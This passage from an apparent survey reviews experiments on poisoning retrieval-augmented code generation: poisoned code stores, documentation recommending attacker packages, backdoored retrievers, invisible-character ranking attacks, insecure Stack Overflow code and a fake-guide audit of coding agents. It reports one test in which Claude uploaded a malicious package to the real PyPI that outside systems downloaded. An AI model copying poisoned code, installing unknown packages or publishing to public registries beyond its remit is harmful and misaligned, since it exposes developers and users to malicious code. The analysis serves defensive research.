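The closest thing to a replication is inside the trial of a defence. Lin and colleagues tested their system, CodeGuarder, against ordinary retrieval with and without poison, and the runs without the defence repeat much of the earlier design. (The defence itself belongs to the section on trials of defences.) They used JINA and the same store of fixed functions, but took their tasks from CyberSecEval, a security benchmark. A detector with fixed rules replaced the LLM judge, with a reported precision of 96%, meaning that 96% of what it flags is vulnerable. They also replaced Llama-3 with DeepSeek-V3, a much larger model. These are the percentages of vulnerable programs in C, C++, Java and Python:

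| Generator | Clean store | Five foreseen entries | Blind poisoning, 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37.9 | 49.9 | 42.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 40.1 | 48.8 | 42.1 |
| CodeLlama | 40.0 | 48.0 | 37.5 |
| DeepSeek-Coder | 38.6 | 51.0 | 38.3 |
| Average | 39.2 | 49.4 | 40.0 |

Foreseen poisoning again raised every generator's rate. The average increase was 10 points, compared with 21 points in the first experiment with five foreseen entries and JINA. Blind poisoning had almost no effect overall, and two of the four generators did slightly better with it than without it.

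The effect was smaller even though the set-up favoured the attacker. The poison came from CyberSecEval's own vulnerable code, so it closely matched the tasks, while the clean store no longer held a fixed answer to each request. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that this gives the attacker somewhat more power than in real life. The generators seem to have used the poison, since their output became more similar to the benchmark's reference code (CodeBLEU rose from 24.1 to 28.7). But a baseline of 39% leaves less room for harm, and a detector that covers only certain dangerous patterns will miss flaws that a broader check might find. Results for C#, JavaScript, PHP and Rust were similar, with a rise of 12 points for foreseen poison and no rise for blind poisoning.

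The evidence on newer models is mixed. *SoK* tested Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3, among other models, and found no imitation when the prompt contained one vulnerable function. It showed each model the vulnerable and patched versions of 200 functions, without retrieval, and the rates of vulnerable output differed by 1.0 to 5.5% between the two versions. With samples of that size and a baseline of 45%, the tests could easily have missed an effect of five or even ten points, but they are very unlikely to have missed the 30 to 50 points that the first experiment implies for an example that reaches the prompt.

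Newer models may copy less. The example itself probably matters too, since in the first experiment it was usually an old version of the exact function requested, and a model given a ready answer is likely to copy it.

The coding-agent study by Sun and colleagues from the first section is more worrying, because current models did imitate insecure code there, and false alarms from an LLM judge can't explain the result. But the agents already had the files, so the study measures only whether a model imitates insecure code it is given, not whether a search would retrieve that code. No published experiment seems to combine a searchable store, a current model and tests that attack the generated code.

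## Experiments with purpose-built poisoned entries and tampered retrievers

Attackers who write their own poisoned entries, instead of reusing real vulnerable code, can choose the task and the flaw and tailor each entry to the request they expect. The idea comes from work on question answering. In *PoisonedRAG* (2024), Zou, Geng and colleagues wrote documents aimed at particular questions and got systems to give the answers they had chosen.

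In code generation, researchers have aimed such attacks at the code the generator copies, the packages its output imports, and the ranking that determines which entries go into the prompt.

### Code written to be copied

In September 2026, Gadey and colleagues tested 85 poisoned entries they had made, 65 in Java and 20 in C. They started from fixed functions in ReposVul, the dataset used in the February 2025 experiment, and changed each one so it still worked but lacked a safety check. In one case, a function that sends a log file to the user no longer checked that the file was in the log folder. They then added a comment claiming the code was safe.

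The store held 85 poisoned entries and the same 12,053 fixed functions as in the February experiment, a poisoning ratio of 0.7%. Each poisoned entry was paired with one request written to match it. An embedding model and a re-ranker chose three entries for each prompt, and every poisoned entry was among the three chosen for its request. An LLM judge, GLM-5.1, then checked each generated program only for the flaw the researchers had planted. It found that flaw in 79 of the 85 programs from CodeLlama (93%) and in 68 of the 85 (80%) from each of Qwen 3.5 9B and DeepSeek-Coder-V2.

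The researchers also repeated the CodeLlama test without the false comments, and again with clean counterparts in place of the poisoned entries. The table shows how many programs had the planted type of flaw.

| Type of flaw | Requests | Clean counterparts | Poisoned, no false comments | Poisoned, false comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing check on input (C) | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Access to files outside the intended folder (Java) | 10 | 5 | 10 | 10 |
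| Input run as a system command (Java) | 5 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Input run as code in a visitor's browser (Java) | 10 | 6 | 10 | 10 |
| SQL injection (Java) | 10 | 2 | 7 | 9 |
| Input run as program code (Java) | 10 | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| Reading or writing outside a memory area (C) | 5 | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| Copying too much data into a memory area (C) | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Rebuilding objects from untrusted data (Java) | 10 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
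| Making the server fetch an address chosen by the user (Java) | 10 | 4 | 10 | 10 |
| **Total** | **85** | **25** | **77** | **79** |

CodeLlama wrote the flaw for 25 of the 85 requests when the store held no poisoned entry, so the poison accounts for 54 of the 79 flawed programs. That rise of 64 percentage points is far too large to be chance, but it varies a lot by type of flaw. The count went from none to all ten for the missing input check, and from three to five for rebuilding objects from untrusted data. The other two generators also produced that last flaw in five of ten cases. Gadey and colleagues suggest that models often replace the unsafe method with a safer one.

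Adding the false comments produced only two more flawed programs, both in SQL injection, a difference that could easily be chance. CodeLlama already copied the flaw in 77 cases without them, which left few cases for the comments to change. They might matter more with a model that copies unsafe code less readily, but nobody has tested this.

The clean run is a fair baseline, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the missing check. Gadey and colleagues used CodeBLEU, which runs from 0 to 1, to measure how closely Qwen's output resembled the poisoned entries and the original functions. The output scored 0.594 against the poisoned entries and 0.169 against the originals. These scores would have been close if the two versions differed by only a line, so the researchers must have changed many of the functions much more than their printed examples suggest. The clean counterparts may also have matched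 the requests less well, and the paper doesn't report how often they reached the prompt.

A planted entry can also do harm without containing a security flaw. *DRAINCODE* (2026) describes poisoned code that makes the generator write longer output and so use more energy.

### Requests the attacker did not foresee

The attack requires a poisoned entry to match the task in a request but not its exact wording, which attackers rarely know. When Gadey and colleagues reworded all 85 requests without changing the tasks, the average similarity between a request and its poisoned entry fell from 0.77 to 0.72. Every poisoned entry still ranked in the top three, and CodeLlama wrote the flaw in 78 cases instead of 79.

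It works much less often when the task is different. The researchers took 50 tasks from CyberSecEval, the security benchmark, that matched none of the entries in the store. A poisoned entry reached the prompt for 8 of them, and 6 of those 8 programs had the flaw. The two-condition formula from the first section gives

$$P(\text{flawed}) = \frac{8}{50} \times \frac{6}{8} = 0.16 \times 0.75 = 0.12$$

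For CodeLlama and the matching requests, the same calculation gives 1.00 × 0.93 = 0.93. Nearly all of the difference between this result and the 0.12 for the 50 new tasks comes from retrieval. If the generator had followed the poison 93% of the time in those tasks, the result would have risen only to 0.15.

Both factors are imprecise. With only eight cases, the 95% confidence interval for the second runs from about 41% to 93%. The 0.12 also lacks a clean-store baseline. If the generator writes the flaw for 29% of requests without the poison, as CodeLlama did in the clean run, two or three of the eight programs would have been flawed anyway, and the poison would account for a flaw in about 7% of the tasks instead of 12%.

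Even a retrieval rate of 16% is surprisingly high for a store that is 0.7% poison, since three entries picked at random would include a poisoned one only about 2% of the time. The researchers had chosen tasks that involve the same ten types of weakness, which probably explains much of the excess. A developer's ordinary requests, many of which have nothing to do with files, databases or web pages, would presumably match poisoned entries less often. Still, the result fits the suspicion that flawed examples of common tasks can reach more prompts than the blind poisoning in the February experiment suggested.

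### Is purpose-built code worse than real vulnerable code?

Gadey and colleagues compare their attack with the one in the February experiment, using the four types of weakness that both studies cover. They report average success rates with CodeLlama of 0.97 for their own entries and 0.67 for the earlier ones.

The two figures measure different things. The 0.67 covers requests for which a real vulnerable function reached the prompt, after the attacker had added five such functions for each request, and it counts programs with any of several recorded flaws. The 0.97 covers requests written to fit the poison and counts a single chosen flaw. The tasks and judges also differ, and no baseline has been subtracted from either figure. In Gadey and colleagues' clean run, CodeLlama's average for these four types was already 0.48, about half of the 0.97.

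It is more informative to compare the increases over a clean store, using the February experiment's results with its embedding model for the real functions:

| CodeLlama, one poisoned entry per request | Increase in flawed programs | Poison in the prompt | Increase per poisoned prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real vulnerable functions | 0.19 | 0.38 | 0.50 |
| Purpose-built entries | 0.64 | 1.00 | 0.64 |

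The values in the last column differ much less than those in the first. (The 0.50 is probably somewhat too high, for the reasons given in the previous section.) Most of the advantage of purpose-built entries in these experiments therefore comes from reaching the prompt more often, which is partly due to the experimental design. Each prompt had room for three entries instead of one, so a poisoned entry did not have to rank first. The requests also matched the poisoned entries, whereas the February requests described the fixed functions.

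The choice of judge also makes the results uncertain. Gadey and colleagues gave Qwen's programs to a second judge, DeepSeek-Coder-V2, which is also one of the three generators. It found the planted flaw in all 85 programs, while GLM-5.1 had found it in 68, so the judges disagreed on a fifth of them. In a later test with a defence, the second judge passed about two in five programs, so it doesn't flag everything. The researchers prefer GLM-5.1 because it is larger and stricter, which is reasonable, but they report no check of either judge against human reviewers. They also didn't run the second judge on the clean programs, where it might have raised the baseline too.

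All three generators are small, with 9 to 16 billion parameters, and CodeLlama dates from 2023. The researchers switched off Qwen's built-in reasoning. Only CodeLlama was also tested without poisoned entries, so it is unknown how many of the 68 flawed programs from each of the other two models were due to the poison. The coding-agent study by Sun and colleagues makes it plausible that a strong current model would also copy purpose-built code, but its agents were continuing a real project, and its average gap was 35 points, compared with 64 here.

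### Documentation that recommends the wrong package

Most programs import packages, which are pieces of software that other people have published. Python programmers get theirs from PyPI, a public collection to which anyone can upload. Attackers have long uploaded malicious packages with names similar to popular ones, so that programmers who mistype a name install the malicious package instead. A code model that recommends such a package could lead many more people to install it.

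In *ImportSnare*, Ye, Su and Qian (2025) poisoned ordinary documentation pages that contained example code. They added text that raised each page's ranking for likely questions and a comment recommending the attacker's package as a better replacement for the usual one. They tried 21 package names in Python, Rust and JavaScript. Some belonged to real malicious packages, and the researchers invented the others, for example by adding "safe" or "v2" to the name of a popular library. They counted an attack as successful if the generated code imported the attacker's package.

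The rate at which generated code imports an invented package is a much cleaner measure than a vulnerability rate, because a program can check the import lines without an LLM judge. The baseline should also be close to zero, since a model is very unlikely to import an invented package that appears in neither its training data nor its prompt.

The table gives success rates in per cent, averaged over the package names for each language.

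| Language | Names | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 12 | 8 | 33 | 27 | 17 | 14 | 15 |
| Rust | 5 | 17 | 39 | 41 | 32 | 24 | 68 |
| JavaScript | 4 | 2 | 8 | 8 | 4 | 10 | 12 |

In the table by Ye and colleagues, only 12 of the 126 combinations of package name and model had success rates above 50%, and nine of those were in Rust. They nevertheless summarise their results as success rates of over 50% for popular libraries such as matplotlib and seaborn, which draw charts in Python. For matplotlib, the rate was 67.7% with GPT-4o mini, 9.7% with GPT-4o and 3.2% with GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was by far the most susceptible model in Rust but was unremarkable in Python.

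Retrieval probably explains much of why the JavaScript rates are low. On average, about two of the ten retrieved pages were poisoned in JavaScript, compared with six in Python and seven in Rust. The researchers instead attribute the low rates to the many ways of importing code in JavaScript, which may also contribute.

A suspicious package name did not reliably prevent models from importing the package. GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek-V3 each imported a package with "malware" in its name for 8 of 15 questions. Ye and colleagues found that misspelled names generally succeeded less often, presumably because models correct the spelling, but a misspelling of scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, succeeded in 45% of cases with GPT-4o mini. Many of these samples are tiny, with 15 questions for every version of seaborn and eight for the requests library, so small differences between names mean little.

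A plain one-sentence recommendation in the documentation sometimes worked even without the added ranking text. With GPT-4o mini and the Python packages, it succeeded in 13% of cases on average, compared with 33% for the full attack. The full attack also put more poisoned pages in the prompt, six out of ten instead of between two and three.

More poisoned pages don't always mean a higher success rate, however. With DeepSeek-V3, translating the Python questions into French lowered the average number of poisoned pages from 6.0 to 4.6 but doubled the success rate, from 17% to 34%. Ye and colleagues don't explain why. The model may rely more on the retrieved pages when the question is in a different language from the code, but this is a guess.

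### How much documentation the attacker has to poison

The attack in this study begins to have an effect when 0.01% of the store is poisoned, a figure often repeated as the amount needed for it to succeed. In a test with matplotlib and DeepSeek-V3, success started to rise once the researchers had poisoned more than 3% of the pages that mention matplotlib, which was 0.01% of the whole store. For the main matplotlib results, they poisoned 0.15% of the store. By the same proportions, that is roughly half of the pages that mention the library, which explains how seven of the ten retrieved pages could be poisoned.

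The share of relevant pages that are poisoned is therefore the more useful number. Ye and colleagues argue that what matters is how many poisoned pages reach the prompt. A store could grow tenfold by adding pages about other subjects without making the attack any harder. An attacker could gain control of half the documentation far more easily for an obscure library than for matplotlib, which has an enormous number of pages on the public web.

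The researchers assumed that the attacker can't see the victim's questions. They used 80% of their questions to prepare the poisoned pages and tested on the other 20%. This is better than testing on the same questions, but both groups came from the same datasets, so the attacker had a very good idea of what developers would ask.

The main tests also gave the attacker a considerable advantage in retrieval, because the system searched with the same embedding model that the researchers had used to prepare the pages. They checked what happens with three other embedding models, again with GPT-4o mini as the generator:

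| Library imitated | Same embedding model | all-mpnet-base-v2 | bge-base-en-v1.5 | e5-base-v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| pandas | 36.0% | 30.2% | 1.2% | 15.1% |
| SciPy | 23.5% | 0% | 17.6% | 0% |
| scikit-learn | 45.2% | 12.9% | 0% | 0% |

The average fell from 35% to 9%, and four of the nine new combinations failed completely. The attack could still work on a system that uses a popular public embedding model, because an attacker can guess the model. The figures in the main table are far too high for an attack on an unknown model. The tests also used no re-ranker, and Ye and colleagues acknowledge that one could weaken the attack.

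### From an import line to a victim

A package can do harm only if somebody installs it, so this attack needs a third condition:

$$P(\text{harm}) = P(\text{retrieved}) \times P(\text{imported} \mid \text{retrieved}) \times P(\text{installed} \mid \text{imported})$$

The published success rates cover the first two factors. For the third, Ye and colleagues assume a developer who doesn't know the package's official name, doesn't read the retrieved pages, and copies and runs the generated code. When Python reports that the package is missing, this developer installs it without checking its contents and runs the code again.

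Such people certainly exist, but the study doesn't measure how common they are. The assumption is easier to accept for an unfamiliar Rust package than for matplotlib, which most Python programmers would recognise. Some generated programs also contained comments saying that the package was safer or that the code followed a suggestion, and these could reassure readers or make them suspicious.

The malicious package must also be available when the developer tries to install it. Ye and colleagues point out that an attacker can poison the documentation first and upload the package later. At the time of the study, they knew of no real attack of this type on code generation. (Tests with fake packages in live documentation services belong to the next section.)

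The attack may need fewer steps against a coding agent, because an agent that installs missing packages without asking permission gives the developer no chance to catch a malicious one. The researchers got GitHub Copilot to recommend a malicious package by giving it a manipulated reference file, but they present this as a single demonstration, without a success rate. The models in their main tests are all at least a year and a half old, and current ones may be better or worse at noticing a strange package name.

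### A retriever that favours certain entries

The attacks described so far don't change the embedding model. But many developers download a ready-made one from a public site such as Hugging Face, where an attacker could offer an altered version. Such an alteration is called a *backdoor* because the model behaves normally until a certain signal appears. Li, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested what a backdoored model could do in *Exploring the Security Threats of Retriever Backdoors in Retrieval-Augmented Code Generation*.

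In one experiment, researchers trained CodeBERT, an embedding model from 2020, to connect a common word in requests with a marker in stored code. When a request contained the word, the retriever gave a higher score to any code with the marker. The researchers then put ten real vulnerable Python functions, each carrying the marker, in a store of about 22,000 functions. The altered retriever favours this unsafe code for requests about many different tasks, whereas a normal retriever does not take safety into account.

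The researchers tested three ordinary words, "given", "file" and "get", each of which occurs in 6% to 8% of the requests. In the best-known result, for "given" and an attacker who could not see the store, a vulnerable function reached the top five for 51.29% of the targeted requests. (In the paper's introduction, this figure is for an attacker who could see the store, but the results table lists 36.64% for that case.) The average over the three words, with and without access to the store, was 43%. Two older backdoor methods never got above 4%.

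Seeing the store gave the attacker no clear advantage. The number of planted functions mattered much more. In the tests with "file" and a visible store, a planted function reached the top five for 12% of the targeted requests when the attacker planted one, 50% with ten, and 83% with a hundred.

Ten planted functions can therefore affect many more requests than ten of Gadey and colleagues' entries, each of which targeted one task. With "file", a vulnerable function was among the ten entries in the prompt for 56% to 64% of the targeted requests, which is about 4% of all requests. The altered model worked as well as the clean one on other requests, so an ordinary accuracy test would not detect the tampering.

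### A second baseline for the retriever attack

Li and colleagues say that the attack causes GPT-4o to write vulnerable code in over 40% of targeted cases. In their main results, GPT-4o's rate exceeds 40% for one of the six combinations of word and attacker access. The average rate is 35% for both GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1. Without the attack, the rates were 17.6% for GPT-4o and 7.6% for DeepSeek-R1, which suggests increases of 17 and 27 points.

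Their results for an older method, BadCode, suggest smaller ones. BadCode hardly ever got a vulnerable function into the prompt, so it should have had almost no effect on the generated code. It works as a second baseline:

| Average over six set-ups | Vulnerable function in the prompt | GPT-4o, vulnerable programs | DeepSeek-R1, vulnerable programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0% | 17.6% | 7.6% |
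| BadCode | 1.5% | 22.7% | 21.0% |
| New attack | 56.9% | 34.9% | 34.5% |

With BadCode, DeepSeek-R1's rate nearly tripled, although only 1.5% of the prompts contained a planted function. Copying every planted function would have raised the rate by at most 1.5 points, so the rest of the increase must come from something else, such as a difference in the requests or in what the judge looked for. The new attack's rates were 12 and 13.5 points higher than BadCode's.

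The two-condition formula then gives a much lower estimate of how often the generators follow the poison. For GPT-4o, it is

$$a = \frac{0.349 - 0.227}{0.569 - 0.015} \approx 0.22$$

and for DeepSeek-R1 it is 0.24. With the no-attack run as the baseline, the estimates would be 0.31 and 0.47. The lower figures are more believable, and also well below the 0.64 for CodeLlama with purpose-built entries. Here the prompt held ten entries, and the planted functions usually did something other than what the developer had asked for, so the generators had less reason to copy them.

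A check of the LLM judge gives further reason to distrust the no-attack run. Two reviewers from outside the research team examined 100 of GPT-4o's programs from one of the attacked set-ups. Measured against their assessments, the judge caught 71.2% of the vulnerable programs and wrongly flagged 22.9% of the safe ones. At that false-alarm rate, it would have flagged about 23% of the programs in the no-attack run even if all of them had been safe, but it flagged only 17.6% and 7.6%. The judge must therefore have behaved differently in the no-attack run, which is the danger Fiedler warns about in work on LLM judges.

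The published percentages also imply that the judge flagged 48 of the 100 sampled programs, whereas the main results give a rate of 29.5% for the same set-up. A gap that large is very unlikely in a random sample. The evidence that the altered retriever moves vulnerable code into the prompt is solid, because counting retrieved entries requires no judge, but the evidence on how much vulnerable code the model then generates is considerably weaker.

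The attack also requires more of the attacker than the others do. The developer has to adopt the altered embedding model, and the planted functions have to get into the same developer's store. A team that buys its embeddings from a large provider, or whose coding agent searches with grep, doesn't download an embedding model. The researchers tested only Python and one old embedding model, which is much weaker than today's.

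Attackers can also shift the ranking without altering the retriever. In *RAG-Pull*, Stambolic, Dhar and Cavigelli (2025) inserted invisible characters into requests, stored code or both. They report success rates of up to 100% for retrieval and 99.44% for the full attack, from retrieval to generated code. Success was nearly perfect only when they altered both the request and the stored code, which requires some control over the developer's request, for instance through a website that rewrites prompts.

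## Observation of public code sources and community-written stores

In the experiments so far, researchers started from a clean store and added the bad entries themselves. Stores in everyday use hold whatever their public sources contain, so their effect depends on how much of that material is insecure or outdated even without an attack, and on how easily an outsider can add to it.

### How much public code is insecure

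Stack Overflow is the best-studied source. *Stack Overflow Considered Harmful?* (Fischer, Böttinger and colleagues, 2017) collected the Android-related posts up to March 2016 and kept the snippets that call a security library, for example to encrypt data. Two reviewers hand-labelled the 1,360 snippets from answers, and a classifier trained on those labels classified the 2,474 from questions.

Fischer, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *How Reliable is the Crowdsourced Knowledge of Security Implementation?*, studied answers about Java security from 2008 to 2017. There were too many to read, so they used a program to find code that appeared more than once in nearly the same form, then labelled those 8,690 snippets by hand. The security-related snippets came from 1,429 answers.

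*Stack Overflow Meets Replication* (Jallow and Bugiel, 2025) repeated six older surveys on newer data. Two of them cover C and C++ snippets and Python questions that GitHub projects link to.

| Code surveyed | Sample | How the survey judged it | Insecure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Android security code, 2016 | 3,834 snippets | By hand and by classifier | 30% |
| Java security code, 2008–2017 | 1,429 answers | By hand | 45% |
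| C and C++ code, 2022 | 388,749 snippets | Static analyser | 8% |
| Python code, 2022 | 12,095 questions | Search for known dangerous calls | 5% with an insecure answer |

The Android and Java surveys cover only code that calls security functions, so the 45% doesn't mean that nearly half of Stack Overflow is insecure. The C and C++ survey covers any snippet of at least five lines, whatever it does.

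The Android and Java results differ less than they appear to. The reviewers found that 342 of the 1,360 Android answer snippets had nothing to do with security, and counted them as secure. Without those, 41% of the snippets from answers were insecure. In its best test round, the classifier also missed 19 of 84 insecure snippets and wrongly flagged 7 of 188 secure ones. The correction for imperfect judges described earlier would raise its figure for questions from 30% to about 36%.

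The share of insecure snippets depends much more on the subject of the code than on the survey. For TLS, the protocol that encrypts a connection and checks the server's identity, 64% of the snippets in the Android answers and 70% in the Java answers were insecure. But none of the 279 Android snippets dealing with digital signatures was insecure, mostly because they only read existing signatures.

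The usual TLS mistake shows why such code spreads. A developer's program fails to connect because it can't verify the server's certificate, and somebody suggests code that accepts every certificate. This removes the error by disabling the check that protects against impostors.

A store filled with such answers would resemble a heavily poisoned one. In the February 2025 experiment, CodeLlama's vulnerability rate rose by 18 points when the store had about the same share of flawed entries as the Java survey found. The increase may not be the same with Stack Overflow answers, because the experiment used different kinds of flaws and paired nearly every flawed function with a fixed version. Neither Stack Overflow survey tested how a model uses the answers.

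### Votes and reputation

The Java survey suggests that keeping only popular or accepted answers in a store would do almost nothing for security. Of the 536 accepted answers, 239 (45%) were insecure, the same share as among all answers.

Insecure answers had an average score of 14 and secure ones 5, but Fischer and colleagues found no significant difference in scores (p = 0.97). A few very popular insecure answers probably raise the average. Fischer and colleagues rightly conclude that users can't rely on votes. In the Android survey, secure answers averaged 4.8 and insecure ones 4.4.

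Insecure Java answers also had about twice as many views as secure ones on average. The difference was statistically significant, but the effect size was small. A randomly chosen insecure answer would have more views than a randomly chosen secure one about 55% of the time.

Reputation seems slightly more useful than the researchers say. The site's "trusted users", who have at least 20,000 reputation points, wrote 208 of the answers, of which 71 (34%) were insecure. For everyone else, the figure works out to 47%. A store restricted to trusted users would be somewhat safer but still bad, since about a third of its security answers would be insecure.

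Frequent repetition does not indicate that code is secure. Groups of near-identical insecure code had 3.8 members on average, compared with 3.0 for secure code. The largest insecure group had 32 copies of code that disables TLS checks. One of those answers contained a warning, six had a comment pointing out the problem, and the other 25 had neither. Unless a system removes duplicates, a group of that size could fill every example slot in a prompt with the same mistake.

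The survey found secure and insecure versions of nearly the same code in 40 other groups. The researchers examined ten randomly chosen groups from these, and in all ten the versions differed only in the values passed to the same security functions. One user had posted both a safe and an unsafe encryption setting because two people had asked for different ones. A retriever would have very little basis for telling such a pair apart, as with the safe and unsafe customer functions in the first section.

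Insecure snippets spread from Stack Overflow into released apps. Fischer and colleagues searched 1.3 million free Android apps and found insecure code matching Stack Overflow snippets in 196,403 of them, or 15%. Nearly all of these apps (180,388) contained the same snippet, which accepts every certificate, even though users had posted warnings under it. The other insecure snippets appeared in 43,941 apps.

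The famous snippet must have come from a question, because only 22,040 apps matched an insecure TLS snippet from an answer. People often post code in a question because something is wrong with it, so a store that indexes whole discussions takes in the broken code along with the repair. (The match doesn't prove that app developers copied from Stack Overflow, since both could have taken the code from somewhere else.)

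### Old answers and late corrections

Of the 17 insecure Java answers from 2008 and 2009, six used the hash function MD5, six accepted every certificate and four used version 1.0 of TLS. Fischer and colleagues explain these answers as advice that later discoveries made obsolete. That explanation fits TLS 1.0 well, but accepting every certificate was never safe, and researchers had broken MD5 by 2004.

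Newer answers were only slightly better. Insecure answers made up at least 41% of the sample in every year, and recommendations of MD5 peaked in 2014, two years after the Flame malware exploited MD5's weakness. These surveys cover outdated security advice but not answers that call a function in its old form, the kind of stale entry that misled models in the earlier experiment.

Users correct answers, but slowly. One C++ snippet that Jallow and Bugiel describe had three weaknesses when its author posted it in January 2013, and by July 2020 an edit had removed two of them. A store built from a 2018 copy of the site would still contain all three. Of the 30,254 C and C++ snippets in which the analyser found a weakness, 80.6% had never changed.

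Security warnings are much more common than repairs. Jallow and Bugiel used a language classifier to find about four million security-related comments on 3.1 million posts. Only 3% of those posts had an edit whose description mentioned security. This figure understates the repairs, because most edits have no description. A store that keeps the code and drops the comments would lose most of the warnings.

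It is harder to tell whether the code on Stack Overflow is becoming more or less secure. Between the 2018 and 2022 data, the number of C and C++ snippets with a detected weakness rose by 158%, while the number of snippets long enough to examine rose by 30%. But Jallow and Bugiel had to change the method for recognising C and C++ code, and they used a newer version of the analyser. Detected instances of one type of weakness rose from 482 to 10,911, and a change in the tool seems a more likely cause of such a large jump than a change in what people post.

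For Python, the share of questions with at least one insecure answer fell from 18.1% to 4.9%. In the same survey, the number of insecure snippets rose from 3,660 to 6,506 while the total number of snippets fell by more than half, which raised the insecure share of snippets from 0.7% to 2.7%. The published figures don't show why the two measures moved in opposite directions, so neither supports a claim about the trend.

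Automatic labels can also be mostly wrong. The tool DICOS looks for insecure snippets by examining how people edited them, and its developers reported that 91% of what it flagged was insecure. When Jallow and Bugiel repeated the work on newer posts, two people checked 1,788 flagged posts by hand and confirmed only 194 (11%). Jallow and Bugiel attribute the drop to changes on the site, although they also found bugs in the tool and couldn't reproduce its original counts. At that rate, cleaning a store with such a tool would mostly delete good entries.

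### Documentation written for models

Some websites now publish documentation specifically for AI agents, usually in a file called llms.txt, which gives a model a short map of the site. Jeremy Howard proposed this convention in September 2024. A longer version, llms-full.txt, often accompanies it.

In *A Content Analysis of llms.txt Files from the July 2026 Crawl Archive* (2026), Common Crawl examined 584,107 of these files and found that software templates had produced 68% of them. Another 1.43% had visible traces of a chatbot, most often an unfilled placeholder such as "[Insert company name]". That figure is a minimum for model-written text, because people can remove such traces when they edit a chatbot's answer.

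Deliberate manipulation was rare. A keyword search flagged ten files as containing serious attempts to instruct the model reading them, but inspection confirmed only four. One contained an instruction to bark like a dog. All four seem to be the work of technical people making a point. The search would miss attempts in unusual wording, and it didn't check package names.

Inaccuracy was easier to find. Thirty-two files stated that their site blocks Common Crawl's crawler. Common Crawl checked 31 of them against the sites' actual access rules and found that none of the rules blocked it. A file that describes something kept elsewhere goes out of date when only one of the two is updated.

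The same kind of mistake is dangerous with software packages. Researchers at an Israeli start-up examined 6,214 websites belonging to defence contractors, Fortune 500 companies and large technology firms, and found 8,265 llms.txt and llms-full.txt files. On 120 of the sites, about 2%, a file pointed to a package or web domain that nobody had registered, so anyone could claim the name. Ars Technica reported the work in August 2026, and Schneier (2026) recounts it in *AI Coding Agents Are Installing Unknown/Untrusted Code on Corporate Networks*.

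The researchers claimed a handful and published harmless packages that contacted their server when a machine ran them. The first contact from a Fortune 500 company came within an hour, and a few dozen more followed, some from other large companies and some from start-ups. The packages also recorded which programs started each installation. These included Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's Codex and Nous Research's Hermes agent.

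In one respect, this test is stronger evidence of real exposure than any of the laboratory attacks. The ImportSnare experiments assumed that the victim would install the recommended package, whereas in this test agents installed one on company networks. The documentation came from the companies' own sites, and no attacker had to poison it, because the risk arose from a package name that nobody owned.

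The test doesn't provide a success rate. Nobody knows how many agents read the same files and declined to install anything, or how many people approved an installation their agent proposed. The sample consists of large organisations, whose documentation may be more complicated than most.

TechRadar's *Top AI tools including Claude, Codex, and Hermes installed suspicious code* lists possible reasons for the unregistered names: typing errors, renamed or abandoned packages, and names that a language model invented. Invented names are a plausible source, given how much documentation models now write, but the published accounts don't include a breakdown of the 120 sites by reason, so their share can't be determined from this survey.

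According to Sophos' *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, Anthropic documented a test in which Claude found instructions to install a Python package that didn't exist. Claude created an email address, registered an account and uploaded a malicious package to the real PyPI under the unclaimed name. The package was available for about an hour, and 15 systems outside the test downloaded it.

One of those systems was a security company's scanner, which routinely installs new packages to analyse them. Some early installations of any new package will therefore come from machines that were not following documentation. The start-up's record of which programs started each installation makes it possible to tell the agents from the scanners.

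### The Context Hub audit

Context Hub collects documentation for coding agents. Andrew Ng, the computer scientist who introduced it, asked whether AI agents should have their own Stack Overflow. Contributors propose documents through GitHub, maintainers accept or reject them, and agents fetch the accepted ones as needed. Context Hub had more than 1,000 documents soon after its launch.

In March 2026 Mickey Shmueli tested what a bad document could do, and published the results in LAP's *"Stack Overflow for AI Agents" Sounds Great*. He wrote two false guides, one for Plaid, which connects apps to bank accounts, and one for the payment service Stripe. In each, he put a nonexistent package in the installation commands and example code. He also wrote that the agent should add the package to CLAUDE.md, Claude Code's instruction file.

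Claude Code then had to set up a project using one of the guides. Shmueli tested each guide with three Anthropic models, from the smallest, Haiku, to the largest, Opus, and ran each model ten times at each of four effort levels. That made 240 runs in all, 40 for each model and guide. A program searched the finished files for the invented name.

| Model and guide | Fake package in the project's code | Fake package in the instruction file | Model warned the user |
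|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku, Plaid | 40 of 40 | 35 of 40 | 0 of 40 |
| Haiku, Stripe | 40 of 40 | 36 of 40 | 0 of 40 |
| Sonnet, Plaid | 21 of 40 | 23 of 40 | 19 of 40 |
| Sonnet, Stripe | 14 of 40 | 23 of 40 | 19 of 40 |
| Opus, Plaid | 0 of 40 | 0 of 40 | 30 of 40 |
| Opus, Stripe | 0 of 40 | 15 of 40 | 9 of 40 |

Haiku put the fake package into the code in all 80 runs and never mentioned a problem. Sonnet added it in 35 of 80 runs, and in some of those it also warned about the package. Sonnet added the package in 24 of 40 runs at the two lower effort settings and in 11 of 40 at the two higher ones.

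Opus never put the package into the code, but it recorded the package in the instruction file in 15 of its 80 runs. All 15 involved Stripe, and ten came at the two higher effort settings, so extra effort didn't obviously prevent them. Shmueli suggests that a fake package seems more believable around a service as large as Stripe. He also notes that the two guides differ in structure, so the comparison isn't controlled.

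As in the ImportSnare experiments, searching for an invented name gives a clean measurement with a baseline near zero. The set-up, however, made success much easier than it would be in practice:

- The system prompt told the agent to look up documentation in Context Hub before writing code and to follow the setup steps in it. An agent without that order might have been more sceptical.
- The user's request named the exact guide, so the false document reached the prompt every time. The audit measures whether models follow a bad document, and leaves out how often they would find one.
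- Shmueli served the guides from his own machine. They never went through Context Hub's review, which could have rejected them.
- He develops LAP, a rival product that takes no contributions from the public. He states this openly, and the results are detailed enough to repeat.

Eighty successes in 80 runs put Haiku's true rate above about 95%, but only for these two guides and these requests. A third guide, with a less convincing package or a less direct instruction, might give a very different rate.

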